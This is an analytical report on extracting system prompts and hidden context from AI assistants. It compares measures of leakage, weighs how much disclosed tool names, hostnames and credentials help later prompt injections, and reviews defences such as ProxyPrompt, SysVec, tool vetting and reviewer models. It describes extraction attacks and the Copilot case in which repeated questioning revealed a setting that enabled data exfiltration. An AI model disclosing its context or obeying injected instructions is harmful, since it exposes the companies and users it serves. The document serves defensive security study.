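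*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, wrongly ranks a prompt with the opposite meaning above a faithful one. The original instruction tells an agent to read a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version that tells the agent to refuse to do each of these things, in almost identical words, scored 84.0 out of 100. A version that keeps the meaning but rewords it and puts it into a structured format scored 27.3.

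### Similarity in meaning

Embedding similarity, which Zheng and colleagues used, is meant to solve this problem. As *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) explains, it depends on the angle between the texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For lists a and b, the score is the cosine of that angle:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

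Studies often turn this score into a success rate. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, counts an extraction as successful if the similarity exceeds a set threshold.

The score can mislead because two texts on the same subject score well even if one contains very little of the other. In one test by Li and colleagues, a stock-control chatbot returned an almost empty report form, with a note that it lacked the requested information. This reply revealed the layout of the form but none of the chatbot's three tools. It scored 82.9 out of 100, while a detailed reconstruction that named all three tools scored 85.2. Refusals also scored well in Xie and colleagues' tests of coding agents.

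Scores from different studies are not directly comparable. Zheng and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues each used a different embedding model, so 0.7 in one paper may represent a closer match than 0.7 in another. An assessor can make a score easier to interpret by asking the same model the same questions without the confidential prompt. If those answers score 0.65, a score of 0.70 with the prompt is weak evidence of a leak.

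### Structural keywords

Li and colleagues propose a measure that tracks architecture details more closely. A language model extracts structural keywords from the true prompt, such as the assistant's role, its specialist terms, and the names of its functions and parameters. The score is the share of these keywords that appear in the recovered text.

Keyword recall can distinguish results that have nearly equal embedding similarity. The researchers also tested two agents that operate a phone, MobileAgent and AppAgent. The prompts recovered from each scored about 82.5 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, but keyword recall was 76.9% for MobileAgent and 33.3% for AppAgent.

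The score measures recall, so it does not penalise invented details. The detailed reconstruction of the stock-control prompt had a keyword recall of 100%, although it added duties that were not in the original, including quality control and regulatory compliance. Keywords do not reliably capture meaning either, since the calendar instruction with the opposite meaning still mentions the calendar, the meetings and the summary.

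### Li and colleagues' test on 150 prompts

Li and colleagues compared six extraction methods on 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest prompts described a persona in about 100 tokens. Higher levels added output formats, tools, multi-step logic and defences. The highest level consisted of real prompts of 4,000 tokens or more, some from public leak collections. In a preliminary test, an existing extraction method recovered less as complexity increased.

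These tests used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model is now old, so the results are more useful for comparing measures than for estimating how much a current assistant would disclose.

The researchers then tested whether a recovered prompt helped a later injection make the chatbot print a harmless preset phrase. The table gives averages, with both similarity scores out of 100.

| Extraction method | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | Similarity in meaning | Keyword recall | Success of later attack |
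|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtraHerO (the paper's own) | 16.5 | 75.1 | 30.9% | 76.7% |
| RememberTheStart | 19.8 | 60.9 | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| Direct request | 18.3 | 49.8 | 16.5% | 54.0% |
| T-GPS | 9.1 | 58.5 | 10.4% | 70.7% |
| PRSA | 8.7 | 62.6 | 4.8% | 52.7% |
| output2prompt | 2.9 | 41.0 | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| No extracted prompt | None | None | None | 13.3% |

RememberTheStart scores highest on word overlap, while ExtraHerO scores highest on the other measures. The paper gives a spread of about 30 percentage points around each of the top two keyword averages, 30.9% and 20.0%. If these spreads are standard deviations across the 150 prompts, the gap between the averages is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But with so much variation, the averages are poor predictors of how much of any single prompt a method will recover.

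The measures also give different results for defences. In a separate test, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt telling the model not to reveal the prompt. ExtraHerO's keyword recall fell by 71%, from 49.9% to 14.6%, while its similarity score fell by only 11%, from 81.4 to 72.6. A company that looked only at similarity could conclude that the instruction hardly worked.

### Usefulness to later attacks

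The later attack succeeded 76.7% of the time with ExtraHerO's extracted prompts, compared with 13.3% without an extracted prompt. The researchers also changed the wording of the injection between the two conditions, so some of the gain of 63 percentage points could come from the new wording rather than from the disclosed prompts.

The result for output2prompt makes this more likely. Its recovered texts contained almost none of the structural keywords, yet the later attack succeeded 27 percentage points more often with those texts than without any recovered text. The paper's text puts the smallest gain at 6.67%, which does not match its results. Li and colleagues suggest that such attacks can succeed with only a few critical constraints from the prompt, despite a lot of noise. That may be true, but repeating the attack with a prompt from an unrelated chatbot would have been a useful control.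 If that prompt had raised the success rate by a similar amount, the disclosed details could not explain the gain.

The researchers used the same injection for all six extraction methods, so comparing the methods avoids the change in wording. The success rate was 36 percentage points higher with ExtraHerO's prompts than with output2prompt's. Ranking the methods by keyword recall gives nearly the same order as ranking them by later success, with only T-GPS out of place. This suggests that accurate content does help, though six methods are too few to show how closely recall and success are related.

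### When repeated answers agree

An assessor without ground truth can ask for the same information several times and check whether the answers agree. A model that copies from its context should give similar answers, while invented details should vary.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested this idea on prompts they knew. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the real prompt each one contained, based on how closely it matched other extractions of the same prompt. When this model was at least 90% confident, the extraction was correct more than 90% of the time for most of the chatbots, and about 80% of the time for the weakest, Alpaca-7B. But every chatbot in the experiment had a prompt to recover, and many of the prompts were so specific that a chatbot was unlikely to invent the same one twice.

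A model may repeat other invented details each time it is asked. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers to trivia and science questions. For each one, they had the model answer the question 15 more times and called the error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. A detector that looks for variation among answers scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Larger models made fewer of the errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

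A model can invent the same architecture detail every time it is asked. For example, if it has learned to associate delivery assistants with cancelling deliveries, it may list `cancel_delivery` even when no such tool exists. StepFun's Step3, one of the models that Zheng and colleagues questioned, named the wrong developer in response to four of five approaches, and three of those answers named DeepSeek. Its consistency score was still 0.770, above the study's threshold of 0.7.

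Agreement is weaker evidence when the model could easily have guessed the detail. Suppose Larkway's assistant mentions `track_parcel` in 95% of its answers when the name is in its context, and would invent the same name in 60% of its answers when it is not. One answer containing the name then multiplies the odds that the name is real by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. A starting probability of 50% would rise to 61%.

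Five answers would raise the probability to 91% if they were independent. But they all come from one model with one set of habits, so the true probability could be much closer to 61%. For a random 16-character code, the chance that the model invented it is practically zero, so a single answer is convincing.

Asking a different model can help catch errors on trivia questions. A second model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where the first model's errors were self-consistent. But another company's model has no access to Larkway's context, so if it also suggests `track_parcel`, this shows only that the name is easy to guess.

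### The correlation of 0.94

Zheng and colleagues support their consistency score by showing that, as their conversations with the models progressed, the score rose and fell with similarity to the true prompt. The correlation was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. When there is a real prompt to recover, more consistent answers therefore tend to be closer to it.

However, a correlation does not show that the two scores are equal. If three extractions have consistency scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 and similarities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, the correlation is exactly 1, although each similarity is 0.30 below the consistency score. A high correlation therefore cannot justify 0.7 as the threshold for success.

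Measuring the correlation also required known prompts, so it does not show how the score behaves when a model has no hidden prompt, as may have been true of many of the 41 models. In the controlled tests, the prompts came from the models' own self-descriptions, so a model could give consistent answers close to the "true" prompt without reading it. The paper acknowledges that for models without a public prompt, consistency measures agreement rather than accuracy.

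The extraction agent uses consistency as its reward, so it learns to favour questions that get the same answer each time, whether or not the answer is true.

### Pseudo-recall and pooled findings

Xie and colleagues had no ground truth for the commercial coding agents, so they used pseudo-recall:

pseudo-recall = (sentences found by one method) / (different sentences found by all methods together)

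Suppose three testers question Larkway's assistant. One finds the three tool names and the others find nothing. The successful tester has a pseudo-recall of 3/3, or 1.00, but a true recall of only 3/8, or 0.38, because the context contains eight architecture details. Several of the perfect scores in the study arose this way, when only one method had recovered any text.

Invented sentences can also distort the measure, since each one enlarges the pool and may count as recovered text. Choosing each method's best attempt by sentence count could favour replies that contain them. The researchers checked the recovered text by hand and found coherent prompt sections with no sign of random or invented material. This makes wholesale invention unlikely, but a single false tool name in a coherent section would be hard to spot without the real prompt. The researchers describe pseudo-recall as a relative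 measure for comparing methods, and it works better for that than for estimating how much of a prompt leaked.

### Scoring the parcel assistant

Larkway has the ground truth for its own assistant, so it can count details directly. Suppose a tester's conversation produces six of them.

| Reported detail | Kind | In the context? |
|---|---|---|
| `track_parcel` | Tool name | Yes |
| `reschedule_delivery` | Tool name | Yes |
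| `open_claim` | Tool name | Yes |
| `tracking_number` | Parameter name | Yes |
| `cancel_delivery` | Tool name | No |
| `claims-db.larkway.internal` | Internal hostname | No |

Four of the six are correct, and the context holds eight details, so

precision = 4/6 = 0.67

recall = 4/8 = 0.50

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 0.57

Precision is useful only if the count includes every invented detail. Jia and colleagues searched their results for names from a fixed list of real tools. The search could catch a real tool that the user did not have, but it could not catch a wholly invented name, so such names could not lower the precision. That method would leave `cancel_delivery` out of Larkway's count, and precision for tool names would be 1.00 instead of 0.75.

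The assessor also has to decide how to treat near misses. The reported hostname has the right ending, `larkway.internal`, but does not identify the claims server. An exact comparison counts it as wrong, while a text similarity measure would give it most of the marks.

### Why one correct hostname may matter more

Suppose another tester obtains only `claims-db-02.larkway.internal`, the exact name of a machine inside Larkway's network. Precision is 1.00, recall is 1/8, or 0.13, and F1 is 0.22, less than half the first tester's score. Yet the first tester learned little that an ordinary customer could not guess, because customers already know that the assistant tracks parcels, moves deliveries and opens claims, and that it asks for a tracking number.

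Serpa and colleagues write that a leaked prompt is valuable to an attacker for the privileged information it contains. They cite a 2025 study in which 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to system prompt extraction, but that percentage does not show how many of the prompts contained anything sensitive.

Larkway could give the details different weights. If the hostname counts five times as much as each of the other seven details, the total is 12. The first tester's weighted recall is 4/12, or 0.33, and the second's is 5/12, or 0.42, so the order reverses. The weight of five is arbitrary, and a better one would have to reflect what an outsider could do with the hostname.

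## How much harm the disclosed details do

The rest of Larkway's security determines what an outsider can do with the name of its claims server. The name alone is of little use if the server accepts connections only from approved machines, but it gives an attacker a place to start if the server accepts connections from anywhere and has a weak password. Security specialists disagree about how much this kind of help matters.

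### The dispute over secrecy

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, includes system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. The entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, says that "the system prompt should not be considered a secret" and that developers should not use it as a security control. On this view, a leaked password does damage because a developer wrongly stored it in the prompt, and a leaked list of roles and permissions is dangerous if the application relies on the model to decide who may do what. Attackers can also work out many of a prompt's rules by using the application and watching its replies, so hiding the exact wording achieves little.

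The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that secrecy instructions are themselves harmful because they make an assistant refuse harmless questions, fail to stop a determined attacker and signal that there is something worth extracting. The claim that they fail to stop a determined attacker is too strong for the best recent models, since 50 of the models that Serpa and colleagues tested never disclosed the code they were told to protect.

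The opposing view is that knowing an assistant's tools and roles makes later attacks easier and more precise. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, writes in the *Tool Definitions* entry of its catalogue of attacks on AI systems that a tool list shows an attacker what actions an assistant can perform, what data it can reach and whether it can send that data out, for example by email. An attacker with many possible targets can then choose the most valuable. In the tests by Li and colleagues, later injections succeeded more often with a recovered prompt, which gives this view some support.

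The two positions partly overlap. One of OWASP's own examples is an attacker who learns the database type from a prompt and then tries SQL injection, planting database commands in input that a program inserts into a query. OWASP also advises developers to keep database names, user roles and permission structures out of prompts. The two sides still disagree about how much effort to spend on hiding details rather than fixing weaknesses.

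Suppose there is a 2% chance that Larkway's claims database has a weakness an outsider could use, and a 10% chance that an attacker would find it without help.

chance of a breach = chance of a weakness × chance that an attacker finds it

With a 2% chance of a weakness and a 10% chance that the attacker finds it, the chance of a breach is 0.2%. If the disclosed details raise the attacker's chance of finding the weakness to 30%, the chance of a breach triples to 0.6%. If Larkway improves its access control and cuts the chance of a weakness to 0.5%, the chance of a breach is 0.15%, even if the attacker knows every detail. These figures are invented, but they show how disclosure can triple a risk and still matter less than the underlying weakness.

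### What an outsider gains from each detail

In the table, sound access control means that the runtime checks every tool call against the customer's own permissions, the network admits only approved machines, and each account has only the rights it needs. Larkway's context contains no role name or credential, so the table uses a hypothetical system prompt to which a developer has added a `claims_supervisor` role and a database password.

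| Detail | If access control is sound | If access control is not sound |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name, `open_claim` | Confirmation that the assistant can open claims, which customers already know | A precise name to use in an injection that opens a claim on somebody else's parcel |
| Schema of `reschedule_delivery` | The values a call needs, but no power over other people's parcels | The means to move other customers' deliveries by supplying their parcel numbers |
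| Role name, `claims_supervisor` | A label that gives its user no rights | A role to claim in the chat, which the model may believe |
| Environment name, `prod-eu` | Knowledge that a live European system exists | A naming pattern that helps in guessing the address of an unprotected test system |
| Internal hostname, `claims-db-02.larkway.internal` | The name of a machine the outsider cannot reach | A specific target, especially for someone already inside the network |
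| Database type, PostgreSQL | A narrower choice of published flaws to read about | The right query language for SQL injection |
| Credential, the database password | Whatever the account may do, if the outsider can reach the database | Possibly every claim record, with the power to change or delete them |

The password is the only disclosed detail that can give access by itself, even when the system works as designed. Network restrictions and narrow permissions limit the damage, but Larkway would still have to replace the password. Someone who also had the hostname and database type could do more with it, so rating each detail separately can understate the harm of a larger leak.

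The role name best illustrates the fault OWASP describes. If the model decides who counts as a supervisor, a customer can claim to be one. Knowing the exact label helps her, but she could probably have guessed it. If the runtime reads the role from a staff login, her claim has no effect.

OWASP also gives the example of a bank whose prompt reveals a daily transaction limit of $5,000. An attacker who knows the limit can exceed it only if the bank has left enforcement to the model or has some other weakness, so OWASP overstates the harm when it writes that this information lets attackers bypass the limit.

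*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) shows how the security company Tenable used a simple prompt injection to make an AI agent with weak controls reveal credit card data and book a trip for $0. A runtime that checked who owned each record and calculated the price itself could have blocked both requests, however much the attacker knew about the agent's tools.

A hostname's value to an attacker can also depend on the assistant's tools. Larkway's runtime can reach `claims-db-02.larkway.internal`, though an outsider's computer cannot. Suppose the assistant had a page-retrieval tool like Rovo's, with no limit on which addresses it could open. The claims database would not answer a web request, but an internal website on the same network might, and an attacker might guess that site's name if it followed the same pattern.

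### Kerckhoffs's principle and published prompts

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. Only the key had to stay secret, and its users had to be able to change it easily. Larkway's passwords and access keys correspond to the key, while its tool names, schemas and hostnames are part of the design. The company should therefore assume that attackers know all eight architecture details, and should check what attackers could do with them. OWASP takes a similar position.

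But the principle limits what security may depend on and does not require anyone to publish a design. Cryptographers publish ciphers partly so that other experts can find the flaws. An expert is unlikely to review Larkway's claims system because a chatbot revealed its hostname, so the disclosure adds risk without that benefit. Larkway also cannot be certain that its access control is sound. Leaving a hostname out of an error message does not inconvenience customers and may delay an attacker from exploiting a flaw that the company has not found.

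Anthropic and xAI publish some of their assistants' system prompts, so users can read the rules that shape the replies. This shows that widely used assistants can operate with those rules in public. It is weaker evidence that disclosing other parts of the context is harmless, because a company can review a prompt before publishing it, but nobody reviews an error message that enters the context mid-conversation.

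A rival could also copy a carefully tested prompt once it leaks, and access control wouldn't prevent this because the rival wouldn't need to break into anything. MITRE's *Extract LLM System Prompt* describes prompts as valuable intellectual property that can form part of a provider's competitive advantage. Larkway's instructions on tone and refunds probably have little value of this kind, but a company whose product is mainly a prompt has more to lose.

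### What bug-bounty programmes accept

Bug-bounty programmes pay outside researchers to report security flaws, so their rules indicate which disclosures a company considers serious. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, offers up to $30,000. Its list of reports that typically earn nothing includes attacks that aim to leak the system prompt, as well as server names, IP addresses, debug pages and most stack traces (lists of the functions a program was running when it failed). Reporting that Copilot had disclosed a hostname like Larkway's would therefore not normally earn a bounty.

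The same programme pays up to $20,000 for server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a company's server send requests on their behalf. An internal hostname could be very useful in such an attack, but Microsoft doesn't pay for the hostname alone. Microsoft applied the same exclusions to its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, in a bounty event in February and March 2026.

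In late 2024, Microsoft's rules listed prompt leaks under model hallucination, as attacks that "supposedly" leaked the prompt, which implied doubt that the text was real. The current rules list them separately, so proving that a leaked prompt is genuine would not by itself make it eligible. According to TecnetOne, a security vendor, engineer John Russell reported four issues in Copilot, including exposure of the system prompt, and Microsoft replied that they did not meet its criteria for vulnerabilities.

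The harm from a leak can still depend on its contents. In its severity scale for AI flaws, Microsoft (2023) rated some disclosures by how sensitive the exposed data was, and named the system prompt as one example of such data. By that reasoning, leaking a prompt that contains a working password would be far more serious than leaking one that contains rules about tone.

OpenAI (2026) has a broader rule. Its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, accepts reports of vulnerabilities that expose proprietary information, including information related to its models' reasoning. The announcement does not mention system prompts, so a researcher who extracted one could not be sure it qualified. The programme also covers indirect injections that make a user's agent leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time.

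Severity ratings outside the large companies differ too. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) proposes a scale for bug bounty programmes that rates a leak of non-sensitive system prompts or tool descriptions as medium, the same level as a policy bypass that produces embarrassing text. OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of the threat model for an open-source AI agent, rates the remaining risk from someone listing the agent's tools as low and names no specific measure against it. That is reasonable for a project whose code anyone can read, but a company with private integrations could have good reason to choose a higher rating.

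### Classification in ATLAS and CWE

MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of flaw in software and hardware. One disclosure at Larkway can fall under both. Questioning the assistant to discover its tools is an ATLAS technique, and the raw error message that exposes the hostname is a CWE weakness.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) gives each technique a maturity label. "Feasible" means research has shown the technique can work, "Demonstrated" means someone has shown it working on a realistic system, and "Realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident.

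| ATLAS technique | Equivalent at Larkway | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Extract LLM System Prompt | Obtaining the developer's instructions | Feasible |
| Discover LLM System Information | Finding out how the assistant is instructed and what it can do | Demonstrated |
| System Instruction Keywords | Learning the function name `open_claim` | Demonstrated |
| Discover AI Model Outputs | Finding a harm classifier's scores in data sent to the browser | Demonstrated |
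| Unsecured Credentials | Finding a database password stored in a readable file | Realized |

The labels are only a rough guide to what happens in practice. MITRE rates extracting a system prompt as feasible in one entry and discovering one as demonstrated in another, although the two overlap heavily. The credentials entry covers searches of systems that an attacker has already entered, so its higher label does not show that attackers have obtained passwords by questioning assistants.

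MITRE's separate entry *Discover AI Agent Configuration* includes simply asking an agent which tools it has. Ordinary customers ask this too, so a message that matches the technique does not show that its sender is an attacker.

MITRE's *CWE-497* covers the exposure of system information to people who lack the product's own level of access. It applies to details such as file paths, installed packages and the application environment. One of its sample programs prints a connection string with the names of a database and its server. Larkway's hostname, database type and environment name fit this description well. The tool name `track_parcel` fits less clearly, because it describes a service the company offers customers.

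CWE-497 is a subtype of CWE-200, which covers the exposure of any sensitive information to an unauthorised person. A leaked customer address would fall under CWE-200 but not CWE-497. MITRE does not give CWE-497 a severity score. It notes that attackers can use details of technologies and versions to adapt an attack to known flaws, and that some error messages reveal exactly which attack will work. The name "PostgreSQL" without a version number helps an attacker much less in these ways.

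OWASP has also widened its system prompt leakage category. In its August 2026 list, it renamed the category "Hidden Context Exposure" and moved it from seventh place to eighth, according to the security vendor Invicti. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the new category covers any context not meant for users that an attacker can read back. At Larkway, that would include the tool schemas and the claims error as well as the system prompt.

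### From disclosure to breach

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026) describes a case in which an assistant's account of its own design led to a working attack. Researchers asked the personal version of Microsoft Copilot whether a link could make it run a prompt automatically. Copilot answered that this was impossible and gave technical reasons. As the researchers kept asking about those reasons, it named an undocumented setting in its web address and described the protections that were supposed to have disabled that setting.

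The setting still worked. The researchers built a link that ran a prompt as soon as a signed-in user opened it. In their tests, Copilot then read messages in a connected Gmail account and sent data from them to an outside server. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released fixes on 18 August 2026. The researchers saw no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

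This case supports both sides of the dispute. If Microsoft had really disabled the setting, its name would have been worthless to an attacker, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. But the researchers found the flaw by talking to Copilot, without having to reverse-engineer the software. The working link proves that the name was real, though Varonis does not establish whether Copilot took it from its context or its training data. There is also no estimate of how long the search would have taken without Copilot, so the case shows that disclosure can make an attack easier but not by how much.

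In the CodeWall and Black Lantern Security cases, the attackers also used disclosed details about a database to breach it, which they could do because access control was missing or weak. Security companies carried out all three attacks, and none is a known criminal breach that began with an assistant describing its own architecture.

There is little public evidence of such breaches, and broader incident data do not make up for that. For its 2026 list, OWASP compared its community's ranking with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify, Invicti reports. Prompt injection again ranked first, although relatively few incidents were recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that expert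 judgment and the incident record agreed most clearly on excessive agency, the risk of giving an assistant more power than it needs. Zenity sells security for AI agents, but the finding fits the cases above, where the damage depended on what the system allowed.

The small number of publicly documented cases is weak evidence that these breaches are rare, because vulnerability databases describe flaws but usually omit how an attacker learned where to look. If someone stole Larkway's claims records, its investigators might find the faulty query within days but never connect the theft to a polite conversation about integrations several months earlier.

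## Defences that limit what can be disclosed

Larkway can limit disclosure before the model receives the context, when the model calls a tool, before a reply reaches the customer, and when staff review the logs. The earliest measures are the most reliable, because the model can only guess at a detail it never received. The later ones have to recognise the detail in text, and they sometimes miss it.

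### Keeping details in the runtime

OWASP advises keeping sensitive data out of prompts, which is easy to do for two of Larkway's details. The runtime can write `prod-eu` in the log beside each conversation, where staff will see it but the model won't. The programmers can move the word "PostgreSQL" from the description of `open_claim` to their own documentation.

A colleague who doesn't know the rule could put a hostname back, so the runtime can search every context for internal text before sending the context to the model. It uses a list of patterns such as `.larkway.internal`, environment names and the formats of access keys. Exact matching works better here than on replies because the text comes straight from a configuration file or a tool result, and the model has not yet reworded it. But the search would miss a hostname that doesn't match a listed pattern, perhaps one from a company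 that Larkway has bought.

Tool names have to stay in the context, but they don't have to be the names that Larkway's programmers use. The runtime can keep a table that maps each public name to an internal function and look up the function when it executes a call. If a supplier calls its tool `spanner_claims_eu_insert`, the context can show `open_claim` instead. This gives the model less information, and an assistant with forty tools might choose the wrong one more often without the service prefixes that Anthropic recommends. With three tools, Larkway would probably notice no difference.

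The runtime can also leave out tools that the current task doesn't need. A customer who opens the chat from the tracking page needs `track_parcel` and perhaps `reschedule_delivery`, and the runtime can add `open_claim` when she goes to the claims page. Ordinary code has to make this choice to keep the other tools confidential. If the model searches for tools itself, as in OpenAI's deferred loading, a user who can get it to search can still bring their names into the context. If the code leaves out `open_claim` when a customer needs it, the assistant may wrongly tell her that she can't open a claim in the chat.

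The same code can limit the tools to those each user is allowed to use. If Larkway's staff have a tool for approving refunds, its schema should not appear in a customer's context. OWASP recommends separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, each with the least privilege its task requires. Separate agents give the company more configurations to maintain. They can also add architecture details to the context, since a model that routes requests among them needs a description of each. Ordinary code can often do that routing instead.

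Access checks on each tool call limit the damage from a disclosure. A customer who tries to file a claim for someone else's parcel gets the same refusal whether or not she has learned the tool's exact name and schema.

### Replacing the text of the system prompt

Some researchers have tried to take the wording of the system prompt out of the context while preserving its effect. A language model converts each token into an embedding before processing it. Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026), in *ProxyPrompt*, replace the prompt's embeddings with a different series that has nearly the same effect on ordinary replies. They find this series by minimising

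loss = (average difference between replies with the original prompt and with the substitute) + (difference between what the model discloses on request and a decoy sentence)

The first term keeps the assistant useful, and the second trains the substitute so that the assistant answers "Stop stealing the prompts!" when somebody asks for its instructions. Converting the substitute back into words also loses information, because its numbers don't correspond closely to any real tokens.

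The researchers tested 88 system prompts on three open-weight models. They sent 193 extraction queries to each of the 264 combinations and kept the reply that seemed to contain the most of the prompt. They counted a leak if that reply had even one sentence with the same meaning as a sentence in the prompt. The table adds up their results across models and tasks.

| Defence | Prompts leaked, out of 264 | Protected |
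|---|---|---|
| None | 254 | 3.8% |
| Output filter that blocks five matching tokens in a row | 151 | 42.8% |
| Substitute prompt trained without the decoy term | 50 | 81.1% |
| ProxyPrompt | 14 | 94.7% |

All 14 leaks were in text-classification tasks and revealed the general purpose of the prompt but not its detailed instructions. Task performance stayed between 93% and 101% of the original. In a further test on one assistant, ten rounds of harmless-looking questions about the system, generated by GPT-4.1 mini, did not recover any sentence of the prompt.

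That assistant was an image generator on HuggingChat, a public chat service, and its prompt contained the address of an image service. The address is the closest thing to an architecture detail in the study. ProxyPrompt kept the prompt's sentences from leaking, with no measured loss of performance. However, if the assistant still writes working links to the image service, those links reveal the address, because encoding a prompt can't hide details that the model has to include in its output.

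Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Can’t Steal Nothing*, remove the prompt from the input entirely. Their method, SysVec, adds a single vector v to the model's internal state h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. They train v on 800 questions per application, so that the model comes to prefer the replies it would give with the written prompt over those it would give without one.

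The tests of SysVec covered five chat applications and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated how closely each extracted text resembled the real prompt, from 1 to 10. On Llama 3, the strongest attack scored 8.43 without a defence and 3.56 with SysVec. SysVec hardly changed the same model's usefulness, which scored 7.32, compared with 7.35 with the written prompt and 3.49 with no prompt. Some of the remaining resemblance may come from the assistant's behaviour, since a chatbot that plays a Stoic philosopher reveals much of its prompt in its ordinary replies.

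Training took about 27 minutes per prompt on one high-end processor. The shorter input made replies faster, and the time saved made up for the training after roughly 700 to 3,200 questions. But every change to the prompt requires retraining, which took 15 minutes when the researchers changed about a fifth of one prompt. ProxyPrompt took 5 to 67 minutes per prompt, depending on the model and task.

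SysVec protects a prompt's wording better than the behaviour the prompt produces. In one test, an attacker who had the same model and could see the probabilities behind each reply used 5,000 requests to train a copy of SysVec's vector. The copy scored 6.89 for usefulness, against 7.80 for the original, but text recovered from the copy scored only 3.35.

Neither method suits Larkway well. Both need access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through an API would need the provider to offer them. Both encode a fixed text, so neither would protect a hostname that arrives in an error message halfway through a conversation. Tool schemas are harder to protect than the prompts in these tests, because the model has to write names like `track_parcel` exactly for a call to work. ProxyPrompt also did worse on long tasks. In a simulated household where the model had to find and use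 objects over many steps, it kept 35% to 78% of the original performance after training on 100 examples, and 78% to 100% after 400.

### Vetting third-party tools

Larkway can write its own schema for the address checker and show the model that instead of the one supplied. The new schema would have fields only for the street and postcode, and the runtime would fill the free-text background field with a fixed phrase. The checker might then handle unclear addresses less well, which Larkway could measure by comparing results under the two schemas on a few hundred real addresses.

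Reviewers also need to know whether a tool's description matches what the tool does. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) automates this check. A language model first summarises the tool's code without relying on the description. It then compares the summary with the description and flags any instruction that the code does not support. For example, it would flag an instruction to write a file in the description of a tool that only reports the current folder.

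The test covered 503 tools, 377 of which had planted instructions in their descriptions. With Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, the method classified 93.8% of the tools correctly, missed 3.5% of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the harmless ones. (The paper's own error counts, 16 missed and 15 wrongly flagged, give slightly different rates of 4.2% and 11.9%.) The best detector that read only the descriptions was 77.1% accurate, barely above the 75% it would have scored by flagging every tool. Results depended heavily on the model, and with the older Vicuna-7B the method missed 98.1% of the altered tools.

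Three quarters of the tools in the test were malicious. If only one tool in 100 were malicious, about 8% of the method's flags would be correct. False flags matter less here than in a filter on customer messages, because Larkway adds few tools and a person can look at every flag.

However, the method could not check the address tool, because the tool's code runs on another company's server. It would also do little against a tool built to collect internal text, because Song and colleagues assume that the code is harmless and only the description is malicious. If a tool's description asks for background information and its code stores that information, the two match and the tool passes the check.

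A tool can also change after Larkway has approved it. Song and colleagues leave automatic rechecking to future work, but the runtime can simply store the approved description and schema and refuse any version that differs. The tool then stops working after each legitimate update until somebody reviews the new text.

### Checking what leaves in a tool call

Before the runtime sends an argument to an outside service, it can check the value against the expected format and the list of internal patterns. The format check is enough for a postcode, but checking the street field relies mostly on the pattern list. The list would catch the claims server's hostname, but not a remark that the claims database has failed.

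A second model can make judgements that pattern matching can't. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer model that examines each proposed tool call before the runtime executes it. The reviewer checks whether the tool fits the assistant's role, whether the user's request supports the purpose of the call, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. It receives the system prompt, the user's request and a short record of earlier steps, but not the web pages or emails the assistant has read, so instructions planted there don't reach it directly.

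With the defence, attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time across the tests, and average performance fell by 1.45%. The defence helped most against direct injection, where the success rate fell from between 83% and 97% to zero for all seven styles of attack. The indirect tests were less demanding of the defence, because even without it six of the seven styles succeeded in fewer than 4% of cases, although the seventh succeeded in 45%.

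These attacks tried to make the assistant perform a different task, so the results don't show how well the reviewer would stop a leak of architecture details. A call to the address checker with a hostname in the background field still uses the right tool, purpose and address. The reviewer might flag the extra text or accept it as useful background. If it flags the text, it gives a reason, and the runtime executes the assistant's corrected call without a second review. Larkway would do better to run the pattern check on the corrected call as well.

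Lan and colleagues found that a list of approved domains can stop a harmful request even after the model has written it. To work at Larkway, the list has to apply to every tool that can open an address and to any address an approved site redirects to. The chat window needs a similar rule for images, because loading an image from an outside server sends that server the full web address, including any text the model has put in it. The list fails if an attacker can read data on an approved site, for example through a public form. It also restricts assistants that do research on the open web, since nobody can approve every useful site in advance.

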